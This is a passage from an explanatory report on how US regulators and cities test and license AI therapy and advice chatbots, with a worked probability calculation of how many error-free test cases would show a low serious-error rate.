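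This law bans therapy chatbots regardless of the evidence for them, even if it is far stronger than Therabot's. One of the state's aims, quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), was to protect the jobs of human providers, which would remain a reason for the ban even if a chatbot treated people better. The law also forbids therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, this rules out a tool that alerts a therapist when a client sounds suicidal.

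The Act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and it does not mention general chatbots. People in Illinois may therefore still be able to confide in a general chatbot, although the Act bars companies from offering a chatbot as therapy, even if it was designed and tested for that purpose.

California took a narrower approach in October 2025. State law already barred unlicensed people from using titles and letters that imply a health licence, but it explicitly covered only individuals and corporations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) lets licensing boards enforce these rules against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms. It also prohibits any suggestion by the system that a licensed human is providing the care. Each prohibited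 use counts as a separate violation.

People reasonably take a professional title as a sign of training, so the California law removes one reason for overrating a chatbot. It does not affect whether the chatbot's advice is right.

### Approval on evidence

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise software for a medical role if the evidence is good enough. It regulates software as a medical device when the maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health, according to its *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). A year later it had still not authorised a chatbot for mental health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

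The FDA has cleared other software, including Motivista in October 2026, a prescription smartphone app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. Its maker had results from a phase 3 trial, a large trial that companies usually run last, and patients use the app alongside a clinician's care (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*). Companies may not have applied for authorisation of a chatbot, or may still be running trials, so the lack of an authorised chatbot does not prove that chatbots fail to help.

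Because the FDA judges a product by its intended use, a company may be able to avoid authorisation by selling its chatbot for general wellness rather than to treat depression. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, so a strict standard for therapy products leaves many people using products that never had to meet it.

The rules would treat a good therapy chatbot and a bad one very differently, even if both were honestly labelled as AI:

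| Rule | Chatbot that works | Chatbot that does not work |
|---|---|---|
| FTC order, if DoNotPay sold it | May claim to match a therapist, with proof | May not make the claim |
| Illinois ban | May not offer therapy | May not offer therapy |
| California limit on titles | Allowed | Allowed |
| FDA approval for treatment | Can win authorisation | Should fail review |

### Licensing AI as clinicians are licensed

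In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on assessing generative AI devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a two-stage process. Benchmarking, like an exam, would test the device's knowledge and safety on standard questions. Clinical confirmation would resemble supervised practice, with the device, for example, working on real patients' records without affecting their care or talking to actors playing patients. Periodic re-evaluation would follow once the device was on sale. The more independently a device acted, and the more harm a wrong output could do, the more evidence its maker would need.

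The FDA has not decided what such a device should be compared with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two possibilities, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of "a median clinician in practice". Half of all clinicians fall below the median, and a device that matched it could still fail a comparison with the panel, as many licensed doctors would.

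Some objections are legal. American states license doctors, while the FDA regulates devices. Lawyers in Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* question the FDA's authority over a device that can do a doctor's job. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* deliberately leaves open whether the agency would need new powers.

Lenz makes the more practical complaint that the two stages largely rename checks device makers already carry out, and that the FDA does not explain how a maker should set the pass mark when a device's outputs vary. As with the bar exam, a pass is also weaker evidence about a model than about a person, which weakens the comparison with doctors in a way new legislation would not fix.

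Businesses worry about delay. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports weighing a device's independence against the harm it could do, but warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could keep useful tools from patients. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, who would bear the cost of strict tests. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the comment period closed on 19 October with hundreds of responses, and that the FDA had not yet written its policy in early November.

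### How many cases are enough?

None of these rules includes a number, but the size of a convincing test follows from simple probability. Suppose a city wants to be 95% confident that its advice chatbot makes serious errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. It might define a serious error as an answer that a shop owner would break the law by following.

Let p be the true rate of serious errors. The chance that one randomly chosen answer is free of them is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent answers all are is (1 − p)ⁿ. The city needs n to be large enough that a chatbot with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

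(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A worse chatbot would be even less likely to pass, so about 3,000 cases without a serious error are enough. For small p, the number of cases needed is about 3 ÷ p. The same rule of thumb gave the 3% limit for Google's 98 hospital patients. If the city decides in advance to allow one serious error, it needs about 4,700 cases, or about 6,300 if it allows two.

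A city could manage this. Users of New York's MyCity chatbot asked about 1,100 questions a month in the summer of 2025, so collecting 3,000 would have taken less than three months. If a lawyer needed ten minutes to check each answer, checking them all would take 500 hours. The review of GOV.UK Chat's app pilot covered 1,338 answers. Even if none had contained a serious error, the review would have ruled out only serious error rates above about 1 in 450.

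#### What breaks the calculation

The result applies only to questions like those in the test. If city staff write the questions, they may leave out the confusing ones that real users ask, and 3,000 rewordings of ten questions provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent questions. A random sample of 3,000 real questions avoids these problems but can still miss a weakness on one topic. If one question in 100 is about notice periods, the sample will contain about 30 of them. The system could answer all 30 correctly and still have an error rate of almost 10% on that topic, which is the rate that matters to a shop owner who wants to change a shift.

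A test result also applies to only one version of the system. When New York replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in its chatbot, any earlier results would no longer have applied. A change in the law can also make results out of date, because a correct answer may become wrong. Reusing the old questions is a quick way to check for new faults, but if developers have tuned the chatbot on those questions, a clean record no longer shows how it will do on others. Lenz notes that existing quality rules for medical devices require new checks when a maker changes the design, whereas generative AI may drift without any distinct change to trigger them.

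Finally, the reviewers who decide what counts as a serious error make mistakes too. If they miss a third of serious errors, the city needs about 4,500 clean cases rather than 3,000. If they wrongly flag one sound answer in 1,000 as a serious error, they will raise about three false alarms in 3,000 cases, and even a perfect chatbot will have only a 5% chance of a clean record. A second lawyer should therefore review every alleged error and some of the answers that the first lawyer passed. A second review will not help when experts disagree about the right answer, as the doctors did over the care plans in Kano.

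### Is the standard too strict?

A chatbot can be much safer than the city requires and still fail the test:

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of 3,000 clean cases |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |

Human professionals would also struggle to meet this standard. An adviser who made a serious error once in 200 questions would have almost no chance of passing, yet nobody requires lawyers to complete 3,000 cases without a serious error before licensing them. Physicians in Kano found some error in most of the health workers' original plans.

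Many people also have no professional to turn to. The FDA says that 57.8 million American adults have a diagnosed mental illness and that they often don't get consistent treatment. When the FTC announced its settlement with DoNotPay, its chair, Lina Khan, and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, wrote that the settlement should not discourage products that reduce the need for expensive lawyers.

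As an invented example, suppose 10% of shop owners break the law when they guess at a rule, 1% when they follow a chatbot and 0.5% when they pay an adviser. The chatbot would almost certainly fail the 1-in-1,000 test. But it would prevent 90 violations for every 1,000 owners who would otherwise have guessed, and cause five for every 1,000 who would otherwise have paid an adviser. It would prevent more violations than it caused unless more than about 95% of its users would otherwise have paid an adviser.

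The weak point in this argument is the 10%, because someone has to measure how people manage without the chatbot. A false answer can be worse than no answer, because a person who doesn't know a rule may be cautious. An owner who is unsure how much notice to give her staff might give two weeks, while one who has read that there are no regulations might give none.

A chatbot's errors can also spread further than a human adviser's. An adviser who misremembers the ordinance misleads only their own clients, while a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to every owner in the city who asks. The city can correct the answer for everyone at once, but only after somebody notices the error. A shortage of lawyers is a reason to let people use an imperfect tool, but it doesn't justify letting the seller call it a lawyer. DoNotPay's subscribers may have had no other help, but a half-page letter was still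 inadequate.

A regulator can also ask for less proof at first and more later. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It is already running a pilot that exempts selected digital health devices from certain requirements while their makers collect data from patients (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*).

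A city could open its chatbot to the public after it handled 300 test cases without a serious error, which would rule out a serious-error rate above 1 in 100. Lawyers would then read the next 2,700 answers, each within a day of the chatbot sending it. At MyCity's level of use, that would take about two and a half months. The city would have to tell these first users that they were part of a test, and contact anyone who received a wrong answer before that person acted on it.
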